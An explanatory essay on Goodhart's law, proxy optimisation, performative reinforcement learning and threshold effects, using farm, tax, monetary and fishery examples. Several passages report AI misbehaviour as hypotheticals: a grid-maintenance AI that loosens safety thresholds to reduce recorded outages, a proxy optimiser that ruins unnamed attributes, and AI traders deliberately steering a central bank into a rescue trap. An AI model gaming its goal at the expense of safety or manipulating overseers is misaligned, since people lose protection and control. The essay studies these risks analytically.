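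Optimising the proxy eventually takes true value below any given level if two conditions hold. The first is that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every $u$, the states that are both possible and worth at least $u$ must form a closed and bounded set. The second is that some attribute left out of the goal can fall far enough to make things very bad before it reaches its minimum. The farm does not meet the second condition, because it is still worth 3.16 with bare soil. If its true value were $\ln x + \ln y$ instead, it would be worth 3.22 at (5, 5) and −2.30 at (9.99, 0.01), and its value would fall without limit as the soil approached zero. Anyone reviewing a goal should therefore ask how bad each omitted thing could get, as well as how much people care about it today.

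### Two remedies

One remedy is to hold every unnamed attribute at its starting value while the AI system raises the named ones. If the proxy values the named attributes exactly as people do at that starting point, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value. On the farm, this would also stop all progress, because the budget is fully used and output can grow only by degrading the soil. The remedy helps when part of the budget is unused. For example, a farm at (1, 8) with one unit unused could move to (2, 8) and raise its value from 3.83 to 4.24. The remedy is difficult to apply because the AI system has to leave unchanged a large set of attributes that nobody has written down.

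The other remedy is to update the proxy as optimisation proceeds. At regular intervals a person looks at the state of the world and either keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the AI system off. Each proxy names the attributes that have the highest sensitivity at that moment. On the farm, the person would name output until the two sensitivities were about equal, and then stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this improves matters at every step, but the proof has several requirements:

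- The AI system must not waste anything. It may lower soil health only to gain output. Otherwise it could ruin the soil for a trivial gain in output, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.
- It must change the world slowly compared with the reviews. If it can shift half a unit between reviews, it overshoots the farm's peak by half a unit at most, which costs almost nothing. If it can shift six, it reaches (8, 2) before the first review, and the farm is no better off than at the start.
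- It must not interfere with the person's ability to change the proxy.
- The person must know which attributes matter most at the moment, including those outside the current proxy.

Because of the last requirement, the remedy can help only with attributes that people recognise but can't fit into one formula, and not with those nobody has noticed. Combining the two remedies gives a stronger result. The world converges to the best possible state if each new proxy names the most and the least sensitive attributes and the AI system keeps everything else unchanged. The combination must meet the requirements of both remedies.

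### Holding things still when the system drifts

In the model, nothing changes unless the AI system changes it. Real soil erodes or recovers by itself, and fish stocks vary with the weather. An instruction to hold soil health at 8, taken literally, would make the AI system undo a natural recovery to 9. It would also have to spend part of the budget repairing erosion it did not cause. With a fish stock, it may be unable to hold the number steady.

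A more sensible instruction is to keep unnamed attributes close to where they would have been without the AI system. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite a similar 2017 proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein, which penalises an AI system for making the world differ from one where it had never existed. The AI system could then leave natural changes alone. However, nobody can observe how the fishery would have changed without the AI system, so the comparison needs a model of those changes. If that model leaves out a slow disease among the fish, the AI system will appear to have caused the deaths, and may cut the catch to make up for them. This standard also treats an AI system as having no impact if it lets a stock collapse from natural causes, even if it could have prevented the collapse.

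In a system that drifts, an AI system cannot keep the things its goal leaves out strictly unchanged. It can limit how much it changes them itself, but only as far as the model of the drift is accurate.

### Goodhart's law

Economists met a version of this problem in monetary policy. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Suppose bank deposits have risen and fallen with spending for decades. A central bank that wants less spending holds deposits down, but companies borrow elsewhere and spending continues. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularised a broader version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

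The companies in this example react to the policy, but a measure can also fail when nobody reacts. Suppose an AI system scores a million harvest policies and picks the one with the highest score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the score as

$$M = G + \xi$$

where $G$ is the policy's true value and $\xi$ is the error. A top score can come from an excellent policy or from an enormous error. Which is more likely depends on how often extreme errors occur. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, extreme values quickly become vanishingly rare. In a heavy-tailed one, their probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so an occasional error can be larger than all the others together.

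Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, distinguish four outcomes, according to what happens as selection on the score gets stricter:

| Outcome | What happens | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The score stays informative and the true value reaches its maximum | Heavy-tailed true value, light-tailed independent error |
| Benign | The correlation between score and true value fades to zero, but the true value still reaches its maximum | Both light-tailed |
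| Weak | The true value stays below its maximum | Light-tailed true value, heavy-tailed independent error |
| Strong | The true value falls to its minimum | Light-tailed true value, heavy-tailed error that is largest where the true value is lowest |

If the true value and an independent error are both heavy-tailed, the outcome depends on which has the heavier tail.

In the benign case, Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that both quantities follow normal distributions. If $a$ is the variance of the true value, $b$ the variance of the error and $c$ their covariance, the average true value of the options that score above a high threshold $m$ is about

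$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\, m$$

With $a = 4$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0$, each extra point of score raises true value by 0.8 points. The result requires the true value to vary more than the error does. With $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, each extra point of score lowers true value by 0.25 points, even though neither distribution has a heavy tail.

The strong case comes from a single constructed example, in which errors with lighter tails made the true value fall faster. This is the reverse of what one would expect from the independent cases. The error's relationship to the true value can therefore matter as much as how heavy the error's tail is.

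The farm also shows that light tails offer little protection when attributes compete. If the proxy is $\sqrt{x}$, the error is $-\sqrt{y}$, which can never be extreme. Optimisation still ends at a true value of 3.16, the lowest available to a farm that spends its whole budget, and this fits the definition of the strong form. The error is far from independent of the true value, because output and soil draw on the same budget.

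Feedback can make matters worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation system whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever the system has already shown. The proxy included this feedback but underestimated it, assuming that the user's own taste counted as much as fifty past recommendations when it counted as much as five. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the proxy and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the version that the proxy rated highest scored 986 on the true goal, compared with 56,539 for the best version.

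El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider the simulation compelling evidence, and its scoring formula probably exaggerates the effect. The formula gives up to 100,000 points for one nearly perfect recommendation but only about 100 for one that misses by 0.1, so a few lucky hits can decide the ranking. The simulation does show that one can sometimes infer very little about the top-ranked version from a high correlation across all versions.

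### When optimising a proxy stays useful

On the farm, the proxy is useful as long as output has the higher sensitivity. When the proxy's errors are random, its usefulness depends on how selective the AI system is. Suppose the proxy and the true value have a correlation of 0.99 across all options. If the errors are normally distributed, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough formula implies that the proxy remains a usable guide even among the top one in 50 billion options. If the errors are heavy-tailed, selecting a smaller share than the top 14 per cent can be counterproductive, and safely selecting the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995.

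Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, reached a similar conclusion for language models. When errors in the score are light-tailed and independent of true value, stronger optimisation can raise true value without limit. When errors are heavy-tailed, an AI system can get an enormous score while being no more useful than before optimisation. They also tested two reward models, which are neural networks that score a language model's text. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They add that the errors are probably not independent of true value. Scores for chatbot answers are also weak evidence about the errors in a fish survey or an economic model.

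Another way to keep a proxy useful is to limit how hard the AI system optimises it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study goals that depend only on outcomes and are fixed at the start. They prove that, under certain conditions, making such a goal safe for an extremely capable AI system would take an impractical amount of information about what people want. The designer would have to describe a safe outcome in detail, and then a great many alternatives, because any particular outcome will probably be unattainable.

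Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI system that maintains a power grid's software and has the goal of reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The goal doesn't include the safety margin, so the AI system loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages but makes a catastrophic blackout more likely. A designer could forbid this trick, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many others to list in advance.

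Marklund and colleagues also prove that a less capable AI system, which stays close to a harmless default policy, can do better than the default even with a poor proxy. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The proof shows that a suitable amount of optimisation exists, but not how to find it. The main theorem also assumes that people's rating of one outcome gives no information about how they rate any other. This is a strong assumption, since someone who dislikes one blackout will presumably dislike the next. They argue that grouping similar outcomes would not help much, but leave a full treatment to later work.

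*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need to limit optimisation. The farm example supports the first claim, since the output figures don't show that (5, 5) is the place to stop. The paper also considers the strong form of Goodhart's law the plausible default. This goes further than the mathematics supports, because the theorems give different answers for different kinds of error, and nobody has established which kind real goals have.

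### When attributes support each other

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that more of one attribute always leaves less room for the others. Real soil also helps crops grow. Suppose the farm divides its budget of 10 between soil health $y$ and work on the crops, and that output is the amount of work multiplied by soil health and divided by 10:

$$x = \frac{y(10 - y)}{10}$$

An AI system that maximises output alone now keeps soil health at 5, because output falls if the soil gets any worse. The proof that unnamed attributes end at their floors therefore no longer applies. With true value still $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, the farm ends at 3.82, while the best possible value is about 4.11, with soil health at 7.5. The loss is 7 per cent, compared with 29 per cent when output and soil only compete. The system protects the soil only as far as this raises output, and ignores the value that people place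 on the soil directly. A system that maximises a fishery's catch would likewise not protect seabirds that contribute nothing to the catch.

The AI system must also look far enough ahead to benefit from the support. A goal based only on the catch leaves out the fish stock, but future catches depend on the stock. In the earlier discounting example, this dependence protected the stock less as the discount rate rose.

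Adding a supporting attribute, such as healthy soil, to the goal is right if people value it for its own sake, but risky if they value it only because it produces food. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) constructs an example in which treating the means even slightly as an end leads to severe misalignment. An AI system that earns a small reward every year for good soil might leave the fields fallow for ever, which would keep the soil excellent but produce no food.

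## When people adapt to the policy

Soil responds to what a farmer has already done to it, but people also respond to what they expect a government or central bank to do next. They may change their behaviour as soon as they hear of a new policy. Even a goal that includes everything of value can therefore lead to a bad policy, because the data used to choose the policy describe how people behaved under the old one.

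### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised the statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. These models were sets of equations fitted to past data, such as how much households saved and how fast wages rose. Lucas pointed out that the equations reflect people's decisions, which depend partly on the policy people expect. A new policy changes those decisions, so the equations change too. An economist who uses the old equations to forecast the effects of a new policy is therefore assuming that people will make decisions as they did under the old one.

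The classic case is the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Forecasting models of the time implied that a government could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unemployment $u$ depends on how far inflation $\pi$ exceeds the inflation $\pi^e$ that people expect:

$$u = 5 - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e)$$

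For decades inflation has varied around 2 per cent and everybody has expected 2 per cent. An economist who has no data on expectations fits a line and finds $u = 6 - 0.5\pi$, which matches the record perfectly. According to the line, inflation of 6 per cent would bring unemployment down to 3 per cent. A government that tries this gets 3 per cent unemployment for as long as people keep expecting 2 per cent inflation. Once they expect 6 per cent, unemployment returns to 5 per cent and inflation is still 6 per cent.

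The standard remedy is to model people's aims and constraints, which stay the same when the policy changes, and to work out their behaviour from those. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* is an early attempt. Standard practice was to change the policy rule but keep the way people form expectations fixed. The paper proposed a simulation method in which expectations respond too, and applied it to two existing models of the US economy under different rates of money growth. This makes the feedback effect predictable, provided that people form their expectations as the theory assumes.

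The critique's practical importance is a separate question. Some Keynesian economists looked for such shifts in behaviour in the 1970s, when unemployment and inflation rose together, and attributed most of the trouble to other causes.

### Stable policies and best policies

Ordinary reinforcement learning, with its fixed rewards and transition probabilities, makes the assumption that Lucas attacked. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, let both depend on the policy in use. Their examples are recommendation systems, which change who uses a platform and how, and self-driving cars, which change how pedestrians and other drivers behave. (A recommendation system may also change what its users want, which is a problem for the goal itself.)

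Write $V_{\pi'}^{\pi}$ for the total discounted reward from following policy $\pi$ in the conditions that policy $\pi'$ produces. Two policies then deserve separate names:

- A performatively stable policy $\pi_S$ is the best choice in the conditions that it produces itself: $V_{\pi_S}^{\pi_S} \ge V_{\pi_S}^{\pi}$ for every $\pi$.
- A performatively optimal policy $\pi_P$ has the highest reward when every policy is judged in its own conditions: $V_{\pi_P}^{\pi_P} \ge V_{\pi}^{\pi}$ for every $\pi$.

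A small tax example shows how far apart they can be. A planner chooses a tax rate $t$ to maximise $tB - t^2/2$, where $B$ is the tax base, $tB$ is the revenue and $t^2/2$ is the cost that taxation imposes. The planner treats $B$ as fixed, so the best choice appears to be $t = B$. In fact people work less or hide more as the rate rises, and $B = 1 - et$, where $e$ measures how strongly they respond. Each year the planner looks at the latest base and optimises again. With $e = 0.5$ and no tax to begin with, this happens:

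| Year | Tax rate chosen | Value the planner expects | Tax base that results | Value the planner gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Eventually | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.22 |

The rate settles at the stable policy, $1/(1+e)$, or 0.67. A planner who knew how the base responds would maximise $t(1 - et) - t^2/2$ and choose $1/(1+2e)$, or 0.50, with a value of 0.25. The planner in the table picks that rate in the second year but then abandons it, because the larger base seems to justify a higher one.

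At the stable rate, the planner's model fits the data and the planner gets the value it expects, but that value is 11 per cent less than it could have had. An auditor who checked only the forecasts would find them accurate and miss the loss.

With $e = 1.5$ the stable rate is 0.40, but the planner never reaches it. Starting from 0.50, it chooses 0.25, then 0.63, 0.06 and 0.91, each time missing the stable rate by 1.5 times as much as before. At 0.91 the tax base has vanished. If the base cannot fall below zero, the planner then alternates forever between no tax and a 100 per cent tax. In this example, repeated re-optimisation converges only if $e$ is less than 1.

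Smaller steps stop the swings, and a planner who moves only halfway to each new target reaches a rate of 0.40. The value there is 0.08, while the best rate, 0.25, would give 0.125. Taking smaller steps doesn't add the missing term to the planner's model.

Mandal and colleagues show the same gap in a problem with one state and two actions, $a$ and $b$. If the policy chooses $a$ with probability $\theta$, the reward is $\tfrac12 - \epsilon\theta$ for $a$ and $\tfrac12 + \epsilon\theta$ for $b$, where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. For example, $a$ could be inspecting fishing boats and $b$ staying in port. Skippers behave better when inspections are more frequent, which raises the reward for staying in port. An optimiser that treats the skippers' behaviour as fixed therefore stops inspecting. That policy is stable and gives a reward of $\tfrac12$ per step, but inspecting a quarter of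 the time would give $\tfrac12 + \epsilon/8$.

### When retraining converges

Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable policy if two conditions hold. One is that rewards and transition probabilities change smoothly. A small change in how often the policy takes each action in each state may change the rewards by at most $\epsilon_r$ times as much and the transition probabilities by at most $\epsilon_p$ times as much. The other is that the goal contains a sufficiently large penalty on policies that concentrate on a few states and actions. With $S$ states and discount factor $\gamma$, the weight $\lambda$ of the penalty has to satisfy

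$$\lambda > \frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\epsilon_r + 5S\epsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}$$

The required penalty can be very large. With ten states, two actions, $\gamma = 0.95$ and both sensitivities at 0.01, $\lambda$ must exceed about 32 million. If the reward for a single step is at most 1, the total reward is at most 20, while the penalty is at least 300 million. Training on that goal would optimize almost entirely for spreading actions evenly. Retraining may converge with a much smaller penalty, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

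In the tax example, a penalty works unusually well. If the planner subtracts a further $\lambda t^2/2$, retraining converges whenever $\lambda$ is greater than $e - 1$. With $e = 1.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, the rate settles at 0.29, which has a true value of 0.122, close to the maximum. This is partly luck, because the penalty pushes the rate in the same direction as the response that the planner ignores.

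People rarely adjust all at once. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models this gradual adjustment by making each round's conditions depend on the previous round's conditions as well as on the policy. It compares retraining after every round with keeping a policy in place for several rounds before retraining, and proposes a version of the second approach that also uses the data from the rounds in between. This version converged fastest in the paper's simulations.

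Without a sufficient penalty, waiting longer between revisions can destabilise the tax rate. Suppose that $e = 1.5$ and that the tax base moves only 30 per cent of the way to its new level each year. A planner that re-optimises every year then settles at the stable rate of 0.40, because it corrects the rate before the full response arrives. If the planner instead waits for the base to settle before each revision, the widening swings return.

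### Reaching the best policy

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, aim for the best policy instead of the stable one. Their method tries slightly different policies and compares the total reward each earns in the conditions it creates. At the stable tax rate in the first example, the planner would try 0.66 and 0.68, find values of 0.224 and 0.218, and lower the rate. It would keep lowering the rate until it reached 0.50, where no small change helps.

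The planner can do this without an equation for the shrinking tax base. The method could therefore work despite some unknown feedback, as long as the effect appears during the trial. A one-season trial would miss the response of a fleet that takes three years to buy new gear. The method also requires many comparisons, each of which is an experiment on real taxpayers or skippers.

Chen and Huang prove that the method reaches the best policy in a reasonable amount of computation, but their proof requires that people's response be smooth, that every state occur often enough, and that a bonus for randomness in the policy outweigh the policy's effect on its surroundings. The resulting policy is the best one for the goal with this bonus included. If the bonus is too weak, the method may stop short of the best policy, by a margin that can grow as people respond more strongly.

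Real responses are not always smooth. A firm may stay in a country at a tax rate of 40 per cent and leave at 41. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, asks what remains possible when people's behaviour can jump. The learner in this work draws a policy at random from a mixture at the start of each episode. For systems that only make predictions, Farina and Perdomo had already shown in 2026 that such mixtures can be stable with no assumption about how people respond. Mandal finds that this carries over to reinforcement learning only in part, and distinguishes two kinds of stability:

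- A mixture is locally stable if no alternative would do better, on average, when judged on the situations that the current policies actually encounter. Mandal's algorithm always approaches this, whatever the response, although halving the remaining gap takes about four times as many rounds.
- A mixture is globally stable if no alternative would do better even when it leads into situations that the current policies seldom reach. Mandal constructs a case in which no mixture comes close. If policies can shift the transition probabilities only within a limited range, an algorithm can get near to global stability, but a gap remains.

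For both kinds, alternatives are judged under the conditions that the current policies have produced, so a planner with a perfectly stable mixture could still be stuck with something like the tax rate of 0.67. Mandal also assumes that people respond to the policy the learner draws and not to the lottery itself, but taxpayers who know the odds would probably plan around them.

### Interest rates

Central banks are a natural test because interest-rate changes work largely through people's expectations. In *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, a discussion paper of the German central bank, Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021) fitted equations to quarterly US data from 1987 to 2007 and trained interest-rate rules on those equations. The rules were trained to minimise a loss that rises as inflation and the output gap move away from their targets. The output gap is the difference between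 what the economy produces and what it could sustainably produce. Rawat reports that a linear rule cut this loss by over 35 per cent. Hinterlang and Tänzer report a cut of over 43 per cent for nonlinear rules, using a neural network as the model of the economy.

They evaluated the rules by assuming that the fitted equations would stay the same, which is the assumption Lucas criticised. The equations describe how households, firms and investors behaved under the policy of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in those two decades. A rule that mostly repeated that policy would give them little reason to behave differently. But a rule that cuts the loss by a third presumably departs from past policy somewhere, and the gain comes from those departures, where the old equations are least reliable.

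The forecast could be too high or too low. In the first year of the tax table, the planner expects 0.50 and gets nothing, while in the second it expects 0.13 and gets 0.25. A new interest-rate rule might likewise do better than forecast, for instance if people trusted it and came to expect steadier inflation. The 35 per cent figure therefore measures how well the algorithm optimised a fixed model, and is weak evidence of what the rule would have achieved.

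Hinterlang and Tänzer also compared the rules in a DSGE (dynamic stochastic general equilibrium) model and found the results robust. These models usually derive behaviour from the aims and expectations of households and firms, so that behaviour can change with the policy. This partly answers Lucas, but only for the responses that the model's builders included.

Wang, Feinstein and Chen (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, fitted linear equations to US data from 1955 to 2025 and compared several learning methods on them. Their reward for each quarter was

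$$r = -\left[(\pi - 2)^2 + 0.5\,(u - 4.5)^2 + 0.1\,(\Delta i)^2\right]$$

where $\pi$ is inflation, $u$ is unemployment and $\Delta i$ is the change in the interest rate, all in per cent. They concede that the weights are somewhat arbitrary. In the basic set-up, the learner could raise the rate by half a point, lower it by half a point or leave it alone, for up to 20 simulated years. These are some of the results:

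| Method | Average score (higher is better) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, which stores a value for each action in 1,512 states | −615 | 310 |
| Deep Q-network, which replaces that table with a neural network | −681 | 438 |
| Taylor rule, a standard formula based on inflation and the output gap | −683 | 502 |
| Never changing the interest rate | −715 | 409 |
| SARSA, another method that uses a table | −786 | 447 |

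The results are weak evidence that a plain table works better than a neural network. The table scored highest, but Wang and colleagues call the difference between the top two negligible because scores varied so much from run to run, and the worst method also used a table. A version of Q-learning with more careful tuning and longer training did worse than the plain one.

More surprisingly, a central bank that never changed the interest rate scored only about 5 per cent below the Taylor rule. Perhaps the rate has little effect in the fitted equations. One possible reason, apart from the Lucas critique, is that choices in economic records often correlate with causes that the data don't show, as Rawat points out. If a central bank raises rates because it expects inflation, high rates and high inflation will appear together in the data, and a simple regression can understate the rate's effect.

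The larger limitation, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge, is that they trained and tested every method inside the same fixed model. Their ranking therefore shows which method best optimises that model, not which would still work if the policy itself changed how the economy behaves. They conclude that such methods are not ready to guide monetary policy. In a Bank of England working paper, *Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model*, Chen, Cont and colleagues (2025) apply the technique to the public's learning instead of the policymaker's. They propose deep reinforcement learning as a general way to model people with limited rationality.

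### Simulated taxpayers who change their minds

The AI tax planner of Zheng and colleagues set taxes for workers who learned by trial and error. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead uses language models for both the planner and up to 100 workers. Each worker receives a written biography based on US census data. One worker, for example, is a 32-year-old founder of a technology company who regards higher taxes as a punishment for success. The workers choose how many hours to work. Taxes work much as in the earlier experiment, except that the planner can change each rate by at most 20 percentage points a year. The goal again gives poorer workers more weight, here by dividing each worker's utility by their income before tax.

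Karten and colleagues built the simulation around a weakness of the Saez tax, the formula that Zheng and colleagues also used for comparison. It sets the top rate at

$$T' = \frac{1 - G}{1 - G + ae}$$

where $G$ is the weight that the goal gives to people with high incomes, $a$ describes how thinly incomes are spread at the top, and $e$ is the elasticity, which measures how strongly reported income falls as taxes rise. With $G = 0.2$, $a = 2$ and a measured elasticity of 0.25, the formula gives a rate of 62 per cent. Suppose that people at this rate start to look harder for ways round it, and the elasticity rises to 0.5. The formula then gives 44 per cent. The elasticity may well change again at that rate, so the economist has to keep measuring.

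The planner in the simulation proposes tax changes based on the distribution of incomes and utilities, recent welfare scores and the best tax schedules so far. It never uses an elasticity. How well this works depends on how long the planner waits between changes. It reached 62 per cent of the best attainable welfare with tax years of 8 steps, 85 per cent with 64 steps and 90 per cent with 128 steps. Doubling the length again added nothing. Workers needed about 120 steps to finish adjusting, so a planner with shorter years was scoring schedules by behaviour that had not yet settled. Waiting did harm in the gradual tax example, but it helps here because this planner compares the welfare that whole schedules produced and doesn't treat the workers' behaviour as fixed.

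The comparison with the Saez tax is less clear. Welfare is higher than under the Saez tax according to the abstract, but only similar according to the list of contributions. The evaluation also used a single elasticity estimate for the Saez tax, made at the start. A Saez schedule with a new estimate every year would have been a fairer comparison, because the objection to the formula is that the elasticity changes.

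In one version, the workers vote each year on whether to replace the planner. Karten and colleagues say this mitigates the Lucas critique because the institutions then evolve along with the economy. Voting does let more of the system respond, but Lucas's objection also applies to the simulation itself, whose workers respond to taxes as a small language model predicts such people would. Their dissatisfaction depends on their biographies and on a penalty that halves their utility when their tax treatment is one bracket away from what they prefer. If real entrepreneurs react to a new tax in a way that neither the biographies nor the model's training text suggests, the planner will not learn about it from the simulation.

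### Traders who study the central bank

So far the AI system has been the planner and the public has adapted to it. At the Jackson Hole conference of central bankers in August 2026, the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier considered the reverse case, in which the public trades through AI systems. In Brunnermeier (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, he argues that AI traders may come to predict a central bank better than it can predict them. He presents this as an adverse scenario to prepare for, and thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks.

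In monetary policy, a central bank sets a short-term interest rate and explains how it will respond to future events. Traders combine this with their own knowledge, and their trades set long-term rates, which affect households and firms. The central bank then uses the resulting prices to learn what the traders know. The central bank and the traders each need to understand how the other reacts.

AI traders could upset this balance in two ways. They can train on all of a central bank's speeches, minutes and past decisions, because these are public. Their own decision rules are hidden in neural networks that nobody can translate into ordinary economic reasons. The central bank then learns less from prices, because it can't work back from a price to the information behind it.

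Brunnermeier argues that the Lucas critique "bites twice" in such a market. AI traders adapt to an announced policy faster and more thoroughly than people do, so old statistical relations break down sooner. The usual remedy, modelling the traders' aims, also fails if nobody can read those aims, and the traders' behaviour may change whenever somebody retrains them or rewrites their instructions. He therefore recommends simulations of many interacting agents for exploring scenarios and stress testing, but not as a solution, because the results may change with the model version or the prompt, a weakness The LLM Economist shares.

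His case for less transparency concerns situations in which the central bank and large traders want different things. He reasons as follows:

1. A predictable central bank makes markets look safer.
2. Traders borrow more against the lower risk.
3. The heavier debt makes the financial system more fragile.
4. The central bank then can't raise interest rates without causing a crisis, or has to rescue the traders when one comes.

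AI traders could steer towards the last step deliberately, and the central bank might recognise the trap only afterwards.

Central banks have traditionally responded by staying vague about whom they would rescue and when. Brunnermeier expects this to stop working, since AI systems can infer an unspoken rule from past behaviour while human traders still don't know it. He recommends simpler and stricter rules, together with randomness within limits that the central bank announces in advance. Traders can't predict a random decision, but they can still predict the average. If a bank rescues failing traders half the time, a trader who makes many risky bets can expect to be rescued in about half of those that fail, so the announced limits matter as much as the randomness.

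In *Discussion of Brunnermeier's “Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance”*, Rajan asks whether the contest is between humans and AI or between humans who both have AI. Brunnermeier says that traders would keep their edge even if the central bank also used AI tools. The best support for this is that central banks publish their reasoning and traders don't, a difference that has little to do with whose AI is better.

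Rajan also doubts that humans are much easier to explain or align than AI systems. Finance already uses collateral, capital requirements, supervision and limits on borrowing to deal with people whom nobody fully understands. AI traders might even go on buying when human traders panic. He thinks the greatest danger is many AI systems doing the same thing at once, as investors did in 1987 with portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling automatically as prices fell.

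To see how likely that is, Rajan asked three chatbots to rewrite the opening of "Mary Had a Little Lamb" more elegantly and got three different verses. He concludes that varied AI systems are harder to coordinate and predict. The verses are weak evidence, since systems that write differently may still sell at the same time. Brunnermeier cites research that fits Rajan's conclusion better, in which simple reward-maximising algorithms coordinated more than language models did. Neither economist reports a case of AI traders outguessing a central bank, and Rajan wants more experience and debate before any central bank changes its policy on these grounds.

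## Thresholds and feedback effects missing from the model

A central bank knows that traders react to it, even if it can't predict how, but the managers of a fishery or a forest may not know that a reaction exists until it happens. This ignorance is especially dangerous near a threshold, where a mistake that would otherwise cause one bad year can wipe out the whole stock.

### How a stock can look healthy until it collapses

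In the toy fishery described earlier, even a tiny stock grows back if boats leave it alone. Real fish sometimes don't recover like this. When they are scarce they may fail to find mates, which biologists call an Allee effect. One more factor in the growth formula adds such a threshold at $A$:

$$G(B) = rB\left(1 - \frac{B}{K}\right)\left(\frac{B}{A} - 1\right)$$

Let $r$ be 0.4, $K$ 100,000 tonnes and $A$ 50,000 tonnes. An unfished stock above 50,000 tonnes grows towards 100,000, and one below 50,000 dwindles to nothing. The fishery therefore has two stable states, full and empty, with an unstable one between them. Fishing moves the full state and the threshold towards each other:

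| Yearly catch (tonnes) | Where a healthy stock settles | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| 2,000 | 94,000 | 60,000 |
| 3,000 | 89,000 | 67,000 |
| 3,500 | 86,000 | 71,000 |
| 3,800 | 81,000 | 76,000 |
| 4,000 | nowhere | none |

At a catch of 3,800 tonnes, the stock is still at 81 per cent of its natural size, which most managers would call healthy. But the safety margin has shrunk from 50,000 tonnes to about 5,000, and stock surveys don't reveal the margin.

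If the manager now raises the catch to 4,000 tonnes, the catch exceeds the stock's maximum annual growth of about 3,850 tonnes. The stock shrinks by only 0.2 or 0.3 per cent a year for roughly the first 35 years, reaches 70,000 tonnes after about 50 years, and disappears some 20 years later. Returning to the old catch of 3,800 tonnes when the stock has fallen to 70,000 is too late, because the threshold at that catch is 76,000. For the stock to recover, the catch would have to fall below about 3,360 tonnes. Once the stock is under 50,000 tonnes, even closing the fishery doesn't save it.

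*High-integrity human intervention in ecosystems* criticises this kind of picture for tracking a single quantity when most ecosystems have many that matter. It recommends looking at all of them together, because the unstable states that separate one outcome from another can appear, move or vanish as the environment changes. In the fishery, warmer water might raise the threshold even if the catch stayed the same.

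It is also unclear how common thresholds are. *Non-linear changes in modelled terrestrial ecosystems subjected to perturbations* notes that evidence for abrupt shifts in real ecosystems is limited. It cites one attempt to locate a global threshold for biodiversity, which put it somewhere between 30 and 90 per cent of the original number of individuals, a range too wide for a manager to rely on either end with much confidence.

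### Why healthy years say little about the threshold

The formulas with and without the extra factor give nearly the same growth when the stock is large. The last column below shows how many separate measurements of a year's growth a manager would need to tell them apart, if each measurement compares two surveys with a typical error of 10 per cent and the gap has to be twice the standard error:

| Stock (tonnes) | Growth without a threshold | Growth with a threshold | Measurements needed |
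|---|---|---|---|
| 95,000 | 1,900 | 1,710 | 20,000 |
| 90,000 | 3,600 | 2,880 | 1,250 |
| 80,000 | 6,400 | 3,840 | 78 |
| 60,000 | 9,600 | 1,920 | 5 |
| 50,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 2 |

The informative measurements are those taken when the stock is near the threshold. A manager who trusts the simpler formula will bring the stock there anyway, because the formula gives a target stock of 50,000 tonnes and a catch of 10,000 tonnes a year.

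Boettiger, Mangel and Munch (2014), in *Avoiding tipping points in fisheries management through Gaussian Process Dynamic Programming*, simulated what can happen when a model omits a threshold. They generated 40 years of data from a fish population that stayed on the healthy side of a threshold, then fitted three models to the data. The Ricker model has no threshold. The Allen model, which generated the data, has one, and the third model, which has a different shape, can have one. All three fitted well. They then compared the models using standard criteria that reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. The Ricker model scored clearly best on two of the criteria, and all three models scored almost equally on the remaining one. The simulated fishery consistently crashed under the harvest policy that was optimal for the Ricker model.

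The error came from using the model at stock sizes for which nobody had data. More careful statistics would not have prevented it, because a simple model is usually a sensible choice and the data gave no reason to use a more complex one.

### When steadiness makes a system fragile

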